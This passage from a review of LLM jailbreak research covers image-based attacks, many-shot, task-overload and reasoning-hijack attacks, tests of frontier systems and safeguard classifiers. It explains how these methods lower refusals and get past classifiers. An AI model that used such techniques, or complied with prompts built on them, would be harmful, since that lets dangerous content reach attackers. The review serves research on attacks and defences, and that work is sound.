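| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.7% | 63.4% | 83.9% |
| InternVL2-8B | 72.3% | 81.0% | 90.7% |
| Llama 3.2-11B-Vision | 39.9% | 76.5% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 54.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.7% | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56.2% | 74.8% | 78.8% |

INFER+ had higher rates on HADES with every model. Across both collections, it averaged 88.6% on the open models and 84.0% on the commercial ones, leading the strongest rivals by 21.9 and 27.5 percentage points. The abstract's figures for these leads, 32.8% and 48.7%, are relative gains.

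The second attempt may account for much of that lead. On GPT-4.1 mini, INFER alone did slightly worse than the best rival. If two independent prompts each worked as often as INFER, at least one would succeed on 79% of requests, not far below the 82.8% for INFER+.

The replies had substance, at least by the judges' standards. Zhang and colleagues also scored some of them with StrongREJECT, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. INFER+ averaged between 0.74 and 0.83 on Qwen3-VL and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the best competing method scored between 0.21 and 0.54.

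None of these models was at the frontier when the paper appeared in July 2026. The open ones have between 7 and 11 billion parameters, and the commercial ones are small, cheap models from 2025. The results therefore provide little evidence about the strongest models available at the time, or about services with separate safeguard classifiers in front of their models.

### How well the image attack transfers

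The researchers had tuned the prompts on Qwen2-VL, so the attack on the commercial models was a transfer test. Those prompts also succeeded on 75.5% to 90.8% of MM-SafetyBench requests with the other four open models, an average of 84.2%. (The published average of 84.6% includes Qwen2-VL.) The choice of surrogate model mattered most for attacks on Qwen3-VL, where prompts tuned on Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded only 58.3% of the time.

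This is far better than GCG suffixes usually do, but the search accounts for only part of the success. With rules and layouts picked at random and no search, INFER+ still averaged between 62.7% and 88.5% on the five open models. The search added 11.8 points on Qwen3-VL and less than 4 on each of the others. Most of what transfers is therefore the general design, which people wrote using ordinary words and pictures, whereas a GCG suffix consists entirely of what the search found.

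Defences considerably reduced INFER+'s success rate. Llama Guard 3-Vision, used to check inputs, cut it from 74.5% to 34.4% on Qwen3-VL and from 83.9% to 51.4% on InternVL3.5. A defensive prompt designed for attacks that write instructions in images cut the rates further, to 12.6% and 40.3%. On HADES, the prompt worked just as well for Qwen3-VL but left the rate for InternVL3.5 at 66.2%. INFER+ still beat rival attacks under every defence, as Zhang and colleagues emphasise, but a fall from 74.5% to 12.6% is a large effect for some extra text. It also suggests that Qwen3-VL had enough capacity to recognise most of these requests once told what to look for.

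### Is there overload inside the model?

Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of overload in the models' computations. They compared simple harmful prompts with more complex versions, where they rephrased the text and moved the harmful keyword into a strip below the picture. The images in the simple prompts had a blank strip of the same size, so both versions had the same number of image tokens. The models refused the complex prompts less often.

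Even when Qwen2-VL did refuse a complex prompt, it tended to be less certain about its first word. The researchers measured this by entropy,

H = −Σᵥ p(v) · log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v as the first token of the reply. If the model gives "I", as in "I'm sorry", a probability of 0.99 and one other token 0.01, the entropy is about 0.06. With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it is about 0.67. The random search in INFER+ uses this number as its guide and keeps the settings that make it larger. During the search, higher entropy went with higher success rates.

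Rising entropy shows that a model's choice between refusing and complying is becoming less predictable, but not why. A well-disguised request could raise entropy as much as an overwhelming one. Entropy is also highest when refusal and compliance are about equally likely, and falls again as compliance becomes nearly certain, so it doesn't measure attack strength across the whole range.

The second test used attention blocking, similar to the experiments of Ben-Tov and colleagues on suffixes. The researchers stopped the text tokens from attending to part of the image, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probability of the original first refusal token fell:

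refusal contribution = (p − p_blocked)/p

If blocking lowers the probability of "I" from 0.9 to 0.6, the contribution is 0.33. The image contributed more for complex prompts than for simple ones, especially the strip containing the writing. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is processing more information across text and image, and that this burden weakens its refusals.

A simpler explanation is that blocking the strip hides the main evidence that the request is harmful, which makes the model less inclined to refuse. The strip contains the harmful keyword in the complex prompts and nothing in the simple ones. The measurements also cover only prompts that the model refused, so a high contribution means that information from the image was helping it refuse. This shows that the model read the keyword and used it, but not that doing so exhausted any of its resources.

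The repeated, branching layout adds more material than any other component, but removing it lowered the success rate of INFER+ by only 1.4 to 5.3 points across the five open models. The unchanged basic prompt in the pair may have masked some of the loss, but an attack that depended on overload should have suffered more. Splitting the request between text and image probably matters more than the layout, and it disguises the request, whether or not that was the intention.

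Recent work on how models represent harm may make a better internal test possible. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a model's activations contain a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model interpret a harmless instruction as harmful, whereas adding the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without changing its judgment of whether the instruction is harmful.

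In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in Llama 3.1 8B during successful jailbreaks. With a role-play attack, the harm signal stayed high and the refusal signal fell. With PAIR's rewording, the pattern reversed. With an attack that hides the request in computer code, both signals were low. The harm signal returned as the model wrote its answer, though more weakly for the code attack.

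They did not test InfoFlood, but Llama 3.1 8B is the model on which it succeeded every time, so the same measurement would be easy to make. If InfoFlood works by disguising the harm, the harm signal should be low at the end of the prompt. If the model detects the harm but is too overloaded to refuse, the harm signal should be high and the refusal signal low. A low harm signal could also mean that the model was too overloaded to detect the harm, so the test would need the control from the second row of the table, a plain request after an equally dense passage. If the harm signal also dropped there, that would be the first good evidence of overload.

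Chua and colleagues also fine-tuned the model so that either signal triggers the other, both while processing a prompt and while generating a reply. This cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B by a factor of 4.67 without making the model refuse more harmless requests. Such a defence could work against dense prompts under either explanation, if the model detects the harm before it finishes the answer.

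## Information overload by length: many examples, extra tasks and long reasoning

InfoFlood rewrites the request in dense prose. Other overload attacks surround the request with extra material, such as hundreds of sample dialogues, a decoding exercise or a long puzzle. Some of these leave the request in plain words, so disguise can't explain their success. That should make them a better test of the overload hypothesis than InfoFlood, but few experiments have varied only the amount of extra material.

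### Many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023, the longest input a language model could take grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) studies an attack that this growth made practical. The attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers questions that the target model would refuse, and puts the real request at the end. For the bread question, the prompt might contain 256 exchanges in which an assistant explains how to make soups, cakes and other forbidden dishes.

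The attack relies on in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently on several kinds of harmful request. The success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, answer yes-or-no questions as a malign personality would, though this is a much milder failure than giving dangerous instructions.

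The examples need variety, but they don't have to cover the subject of the request. When the request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone failed. Examples drawn from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues also measured the probability p that a model would write a particular harmful reply after n examples. On average, its negative logarithm followed a power law:

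−log p = C · n^(−α) + K

C reflects how unlikely the reply is with few examples, α is how fast the model learns from more of them, and K is a floor that no number of examples can get below. Suppose that α is 0.5, K is 0 and C is 16. Going from 4 to 64 examples multiplies n by 16, which divides the negative log-probability by √16 = 4, from 8 to 2. The last column of the table shows the effect of doubling C:

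| Examples | −log p when C = 16 | Probability when C = 16 | Probability when C = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.0 | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 2.0 | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| 256 | 1.0 | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 36.8% |

If C doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, but can still reach it. Anil and colleagues found that safety training with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning raised C and left α about the same. They got a similar result when they trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples.

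A higher C might be enough to protect a model that accepts only short prompts, but an attacker can lower C again by adding another jailbreak. Combining the examples with an instruction that creates competing objectives made harmful replies more likely at every length tested. Adding a GCG suffix helped a lot with no examples and much less with many, perhaps because the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt.

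Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger α. If α were 0.75 instead of 0.5, going from 4 to 64 examples would divide the negative log-probability by 8 instead of 4. Similar laws described how models learned harmless tasks from examples, which is the main evidence that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning. This similarity also suggests that developers may find it hard to remove the weakness without making models worse at learning from examples in general. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar power law for Llama 3.1 8B.

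Defences that alter the prompt gave mixed results. With 205 examples on deception, the attack succeeded 61% of the time. Adding sample refusals at the start of the prompt lowered this only to 54%, while adding written warnings before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. A few refusals probably can't outweigh 205 examples of compliance, whereas a warning at the end is among the last things the model processes. The attackers didn't adapt their prompts to the warnings, and Anil and colleagues left the study of drawbacks for ordinary users to later work.

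### Do the examples have to be harmful?

If many-shot jailbreaking works only through in-context learning, harmless text of the same length should not jailbreak a model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*. They gave Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, varying the material that filled the prompts and adding one of 50 clearly harmful requests to each.

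On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. So did a single harmless exchange repeated hundreds of times, and *Lorem ipsum*, the meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The researchers also filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples, and found that success depended mainly on the context length in tokens.

Harmless exchanges could work by in-context learning, because the assistant in them answers every question. *Lorem ipsum* in running text contains no such exchanges, so its success is better evidence for an effect of length. But these prompts opened with an instruction that the researchers classed as malicious. When they used a safe instruction with harmful examples, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was near its maximum length. The experiments therefore show that filler can strengthen an existing jailbreak, but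 they provide much less evidence about whether filler alone can jailbreak a model.

The results also conflict with the earlier study in two ways. Kim and colleagues found no consistent advantage for examples on varied topics, possibly because they took theirs from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write new ones. The success rate also often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, instead of rising steadily. A smooth power law for the probability of particular replies neither predicts nor rules out such a curve for the success rate.

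### Newer tests of long prompts

Later work has mostly replaced harmful examples with harmless padding. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) hides the request in long, model-written passages on the same subject, and *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) builds similar material to test reasoning models. The choice of padding can affect the result. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests AI agents with random tokens, unrelated text, related text and extra tasks, and notes that padding about a subject such as fraud could make a model refuse more.

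Padding makes a prompt longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these effects for safeguard classifiers. One set of prompts places a harmful text at one of five positions in neutral material. A control set repeats the harmful text to fill the same length, so nothing dilutes it. A classifier has a problem with dilution if it fails only on the first set, and with length if it fails on both. The same control would be useful for testing a chat model's own refusals.

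*Constitutional adapters* (2026) tests how well defences work when prompts are padded. With short prompts, a protective system prompt worked about as well as defences that adjust the model's activations. As the prompts grew longer, the model became less protected with the system prompt than without one, while the best activation-based defences remained effective. These defences act at every token, so they don't depend on the model still attending to an instruction thousands of tokens back. The padding test used one family of fixed jailbreak templates, so it doesn't show how well the defences would work against an attacker who adapts.

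### Extra tasks before the request

In *Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave models a decoding exercise before a plainly worded request. Unlike filler, the exercise required work from the model, which had to look up strings of characters in a random table and write down what they stood for. Dong and colleagues argue that a model has limited processing capacity when it answers directly, and that the exercise leaves too little of it for safety.

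The success rate on Llama 3-8B rose from 1% to 64% on JailbreakBench requests, as judged by a larger Llama model. The attack almost never worked on Llama 2-7B. Its success rate reached 100% on AdvBench requests with Mistral-7B, but that model complied with 58% of them without an attack.

The researchers varied the size of the table, the length of each string and the number of strings. Attack success rose most clearly with the number of strings, which also made the model worse at the exercise. A larger table makes the prompt longer, but it hardly affected accuracy on the exercise and produced no steady rise in attack success. This suggests that the work the model has to do matters more than the prompt's length, though the study did not test plain filler of the same length as a control.

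The results still don't establish that the models ran out of capacity. Llama 3-8B followed harmless instructions about as well after the exercise as without it, and sometimes better. Dong and colleagues infer that safety is more sensitive to a shortage of resources than ordinary tasks are. Another possibility is that the exercise makes the model start its reply with harmless decoding instead of a refusal. Safety training acts most strongly on the first few tokens, so a model that has already started the task may continue. Having the model copy the same number of strings, with nothing to decode, would help distinguish between the two explanations.

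The long-context *Cognitive Overload Attack* by Upadhayay and two co-authors stacks several tasks, such as writing out numbers in words and spelling text backwards. As the load increased, models got worse at ordinary work, writing worse code for drawing an owl and scoring lower on 100 general questions. This decline fits the idea of a limited capacity better than the steady performance in the decoding study does.

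The jailbreak results are harder to interpret, because the attack also broke up the letters of every request with irrelevant tags. It began at the lowest load and moved up a level after each failure, so its total success rate could only rise. These are the numbers of requests that first succeeded at each level:

| Target and request set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Total |
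|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, 232 requests | 213 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 232 |
| GPT-4, the same 232 requests | 115 | 49 | 21 | 9 | 0 | 17 | 211 |
| GPT-4, 100 JailbreakBench requests | 0 | 0 | 42 | 28 | 12 | 8 | 90 |

Claude 3 Opus complied with 92% of the requests at the lowest load, so most of that result did not depend on heavy overload and could come from the disguise. The last row is better evidence that load has an effect, since the first two levels never worked and the third worked on 42 requests. But each level added different tasks as well as more work, the attack tried several paraphrases of each request, and there was no control for length alone.

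The tasks that worked on these models failed on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was good at detecting the hidden requests. The researchers got 53% of the JailbreakBench requests through only after changing both the tasks and the disguise. Llama Guard 2, a safeguard classifier, did not flag any of the original attack's inputs. It did not have to perform the tasks, so its failure is more likely due to the disguise than to overload.

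### Long harmless reasoning

A reasoning model can generate the long filler text itself. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), Zhao, Fu and colleagues gave models a harmless but difficult puzzle followed by a harmful request. The models sometimes reasoned about the puzzle for more than five minutes before answering. An attacker model wrote each prompt, then revised it based on whether the target model refused and how long it reasoned.

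The researchers tested 100 requests from HarmBench and compared the attack with three earlier ones designed for reasoning models:

| Target model | Best earlier attack | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 65% | 94% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 66% | 100% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 22% | 94% |

The attack also succeeded on every request with four other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The rate for Claude 4 Sonnet is notable because, in another study, the model resisted reasoning models that tried to persuade it on nearly every request. However, the two studies used different requests and judges. Zhao and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the targets.

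The attack doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length either, because the attacker model also disguises the request by working it into the terms of the puzzle. A pilot study with the open model s1-32B varied length more directly. The model complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% with its normal reasoning, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The instruction to reason at length could still have affected the answers in other ways.

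### The refusal signal during long reasoning

Zhao and colleagues looked for an explanation in Qwen3-14B's internal activations. They computed a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method and confirmed that it controlled refusals in this reasoning model too.

They then kept the same puzzle and request and shortened the model's reasoning to lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. With harmful requests, activation along the refusal direction fell as the reasoning got longer, mostly in the later layers, but it changed little with harmless ones. GPT-OSS-20B showed a weaker version of the same pattern over a shorter range.

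Attention changed in the same direction. The researchers measured

attention ratio = attention to the harmful request / attention to the puzzle's text

The ratio fell from 0.190 after 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 0.158 after 4,000, a drop of about 17%. Zhao and colleagues identified the attention heads whose ratio fell most consistently as the reasoning grew. Disabling six of these heads weakened the refusal signal more than disabling six random ones, so they seem to contribute to refusal. The researchers call the whole effect refusal dilution.

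This is better evidence on length than the other attacks provide, because the prompt stayed the same. However, the researchers measured activations at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model considers the request, and the signal might recover once it does. They also didn't measure in this test whether the model complied at each length.

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) gives another reason not to rely on a single measurement. In four open reasoning models, what the model wrote in its chain of thought strongly affected whether it refused. In models trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, small differences in the opening sentence of the reasoning could decide whether the model refused. In the reasoning models, removing a refusal direction increased harmful compliance less reliably than in models that don't reason, and it damaged other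 abilities. A weaker refusal signal before the model starts reasoning may therefore matter less than what the model writes in its reasoning.

### Does more reasoning help or hurt?

FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, takes nearly the opposite view. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, write that higher reasoning levels "generally make models harder to jailbreak". Longer reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a trick, and gives a monitor that reads the reasoning more chance to flag it. This is their reason for testing models at high reasoning settings, not an experimental result.

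*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, an OpenAI paper by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), tested o1-preview and o1-mini on arithmetic problems accompanied by text the models were told to ignore. The attacker filled that text with many examples of wrong answers. As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the success rate of this many-shot attack tended towards zero. In some cases it rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

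Extra reasoning helped less reliably against harmful requests. An attacker model often found a wording that didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not lower the attacker's success rate. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule only when it is clear what the rule forbids.

These findings are compatible with Chain-of-Thought Hijacking if the subject of the reasoning matters more than its length. Longer reasoning should help if the model uses it to check a request against the rules, but not necessarily if it works on a puzzle. Zaremba and colleagues themselves suggested that attackers might use "nerd-sniping", or drawing someone into an absorbing problem. A reasoning setting roughly controls how much a model reasons, but an attacker can still influence what it reasons about.

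The hijacking study's one direct comparison of reasoning-effort settings weakly supports this reading. On GPT-5 mini, the attack succeeded on 72% of requests at minimal effort, 76% at low effort and 68% at high effort. With only 50 requests, the highest and lowest rates differ by four successes. The test shows no clear effect, so it doesn't support a general claim that reasoning either protects models or weakens them.

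The type of attack could also explain part of the disagreement. FAR.AI used only static attacks, whereas the hijacking prompts were revised after each failure, partly to make the target reason for longer. A higher setting might stop most fixed prompts and still fail against one tuned to exploit it. FAR.AI's models were also newer, and companies may have improved their training or added monitors since 2025. Zhao and colleagues told the major developers about the attack before publication. Rerunning it on current models would show whether it still works.

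In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), longer reasoning made small open models more resistant to prompt injection and to attempts to extract secrets. It made them less robust when attackers could see the reasoning, since a secret left out of the final answer can still appear in the chain of thought.

A higher reasoning level is probably a good default against ordinary jailbreaks, but it is a poor safeguard when an attacker can give the model another task to reason about.

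### One mechanism or several?

These attacks all surround a request with a lot of other material, but they don't seem to share a single mechanism. Many-shot jailbreaking on Claude 2.0 depended on what the model learned from the examples, not on length alone, since varied examples worked where the same number of narrow ones failed. Chain-of-Thought Hijacking gives the model no examples of compliance to learn from. The best evidence for how it works is that the model's refusal signal weakens during long reasoning.

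The success of *Lorem ipsum* on Llama models looks more like this second effect, though nobody measured the refusal signal in those experiments. Length may therefore also explain some of the success of many-shot attacks on the same models. The explanation for the task-based attacks is the least certain, since disguise or a harmless start to the reply could account for much of the success their inventors attribute to overload.

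A defence against one of these attacks may not stop the other. Training a model not to copy harmful examples would do little against a long puzzle, because the puzzle contains no such examples. Keeping the request prominent throughout the reasoning might help against the puzzle, but a model can attend closely to a request and still follow the pattern of 256 earlier examples.

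## Attacks on deployed frontier systems

Most experiments so far tested one kind of attack on a model by itself. Someone who attacks a hosted model can combine several techniques, but also has to get past any safeguard classifiers the company runs. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested this situation for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard by sending the same attacks to the flagship models of four companies through the companies' own interfaces. They counted a reply only if it got past every layer of defense.

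### 1,500 combined attacks

The researchers started with 67 techniques, most of which use semantic obfuscation. They adapted them mainly from published papers, code repositories and online forums, but avoided copying public prompts word for word because companies often block the exact wording. Of the 67 techniques, 23 carry the harmful request and can work alone. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a persona, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The other six are fixed follow-up messages sent after the model's first reply.

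Each attack used one of the 23 techniques for carrying the request and at most one change of form, since the models often couldn't parse two. These limits still allow more than 100 million combinations. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, picked another 500.

The researchers tested these attacks on 360 requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Half were technical requests with no innocent reading, and the other half stated a harmful aim openly. They first sent every request ten times without an attack. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. Nearly all the later successes were therefore due to the attacks.

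Sending 1,500 attacks with 360 requests to four models would take more than two million prompts, so the researchers tested in three stages. They kept a separate score for each attack on each model in each domain:

1. Try the attack on eight requests from the domain, and continue if it works on at least four.
2. Try it on 24 different requests, and continue if it works on at least half.
3. Try it on all 72 requests in the domain. It counts as a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75%, or 54 of them.

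The first stage takes only 240,000 prompts and loses few good attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of the eight, while one that works on 20% has a 6% chance.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
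| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The expert chose half as many attacks as were chosen at random, so the expert's advantage is larger in percentages than in counts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. The expert did not tailor the attacks to any model, so a tailored set would probably do better.

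Random and expert attacks worked best on the same models in the same domains, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across Grok and Gemini. The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, mostly by avoiding techniques that rarely help.

The two resistant companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also did well. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for either model. Grok 4.5 improved on Grok 4.3 only in biology, where expert choice found ten universal jailbreaks for the older model and none for the newer one. The other four domains were about as weak as before or weaker.

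### The judge's mistakes

GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply three times, for compliance, for relevance to the request, and for how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A reply had to pass all three tests to count as a success. The researchers compared these verdicts with human labels for 600 replies, then had people recheck the 84 disagreements without knowing which verdict was the model's. After this review, the model's verdicts matched the human labels for 89% of the replies. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes.

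Missing that many successes makes the 75% threshold much harder to reach. If the judge's mistakes were random, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed 33% of real successes, so even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%.

This calculation is rough. The researchers chose two thirds of the replies to balance the judge's successes and failures, which can distort the miss rate, and ten attacks did pass the threshold for biology on Grok 4.3. But the published counts are probably too low, and the lack of universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence than it looks.

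Jailbreaks missed by the judge are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. The labelled sample included 100 replies each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and people counted none of the 200 as a real jailbreak after the review. The researchers didn't repeat the check on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.5.

They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. The most capable model in the study by Zhu and colleagues still lost 7.7% of its accuracy, so Timm and colleagues put it too strongly when they cite that study to argue that the jailbreak tax disappears as models improve.

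### What a universal jailbreak costs

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount spent on random attacks divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, though, and would stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected cost for an attacker who tries attacks in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs a longer test only on the promising ones:

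cost = c · [8 + s(103 − 8)] · (N/W) · R

Here c is the price of one attempt and s is the share of attacks that pass the short test. The longer test takes 103 attempts, enough to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75%. N is the number of attacks in the pool and W is the number expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try N/W attacks. R raises the cost when the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten separate ideas.

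Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents, 10% of attacks pass the short test, one in 50 is universal and R is 2. Each attack then takes 17.5 attempts on average, and the expected cost is $0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $35, compared with $206 without the short test.

The estimates for the two weaker models were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
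| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain. An attack only had to be universal in one domain to count. Most of the random attacks were universal in only one, and none was universal for biology on Grok 4.5. The post also gives $24 as the cost for Grok in the cyber domain, presumably using the simpler measure, since the estimate above is $206.

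The $14,200 figure is the researchers' estimate of the cost of 333 attempts, the statistical minimum an attacker should expect to need. When none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 attacks of this kind would, or one in 333. A lucky attacker could still pay much less. If exactly three in 1,000 attacks worked, the chance of finding one within the first 100 would be 26%.

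The limit is the same for every model and domain in which the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to an attacker who has FAR.AI's toolkit and uses it in this way. As Timm and colleagues acknowledge, the costs are best used to compare models, because they exclude the expert work of building the toolkit.

### Where the systems blocked requests

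Some of the requests never reached the model. Timm and colleagues recorded how often each company's service rejected a plain request, with no jailbreak, before the model generated anything. Averaged over the two kinds of request, the shares were:

| Subject of the request | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 82% | 99% | 100% | 90% |
| Cyber | 0% | 0% | 100% | 88% |
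| Chemical | 39% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | 0% | 100% | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8% |

All four companies screened biology heavily, and it was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of their current models. This suggests that the screening helped, though the judge's misses in biology may also have contributed to the result. Partial screening was less effective. Grok 4.5 rejected 39% of the plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the domain where jailbreaking it took the least effort.

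Attacks can fail even when a service doesn't block requests early. GPT-5.6 Sol's service let through nearly all the chemical and explosives requests, but no attack in those domains was universal. The model's own refusals, or checks on its reasoning and output, must have stopped the attacks, though an outside tester can't tell which.

### How developers train and test the classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of such classifiers. Sharma and colleagues generate training examples from a written list of rules, which they call a "constitution". If bread were the forbidden subject, the list would forbid baking instructions but permit questions about wheat farming or sandwiches. The examples include both forbidden and permitted content. The researchers had models paraphrase them, translate them and put them into the form of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would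 learn to recognise the same content in disguise. The permitted examples are as important as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained only on forbidden content might learn to block every mention of bread. When the rules change, the developer can edit the list and generate new training data.

The researchers tested an early version by offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But this version refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

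An improved version of the classifiers let through 4.4% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts written by a model, compared with 86% without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week in February 2025, challenging participants to get the model to answer eight questions. Of the 339 participants, four got answers to all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

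The 2026 system of Cunningham and colleagues was cheaper, mainly because of its two stages. If a fraction e of exchanges goes on to the expensive classifier, the average cost per exchange is

cost = c_screen + e · c_classifier

For example, if the screen uses 0.5% as much compute per exchange as the second classifier and passes on 2% of exchanges, the total is 2.5% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on every exchange. This is a fortyfold reduction, the same as Cunningham and colleagues reported. The screen has to be sensitive, because any attack it misses never reaches the second classifier.

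Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the 2026 classifiers, and none of them got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. In 198,000 attempts on the final system, they found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. These are Anthropic's own tests, and the red-teamers spent less than half as much effort as those in the 2025 public demonstration, so the results don't directly show how much harder the new system is to break.

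### The cost to people with harmless questions

The 2026 system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic, but it may flag people who work near a forbidden subject much more often. Most traffic has nothing to do with biology, so the overall rate could be this low even if the system blocked a large share of biologists' questions.

FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 in mid-July. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). FAR.AI's biology result therefore describes stricter safeguards than users faced a month later, and the attacks might do better on the looser ones.

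The leaderboard doesn't measure false alarms at all. A service that refused everything would get a perfect score on it.

Safeguards can also change without an announcement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has been sending models the same 542 biology prompts at regular intervals. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models' results hardly changed between early October and early November, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A jailbreak success rate for a hosted model can go out of date just as quickly, even when the model's name stays the same.

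### A narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5

A system can resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still have a narrower weakness that matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government suspended access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. The security company F5 (2026) reports that Amazon researchers had used the jailbreak to make the model identify a few known software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected to the suspension, arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and not universal.

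The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The classifier Anthropic added blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported. That figure measures performance against one known technique, not new ones. FAR.AI ran its tests two weeks after the repair, so they don't show how the original version would have done.

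The leaderboard would probably have missed this jailbreak anyway, because an attack that worked on a few cyber requests would have failed at the first stage.

### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and other open-weight models

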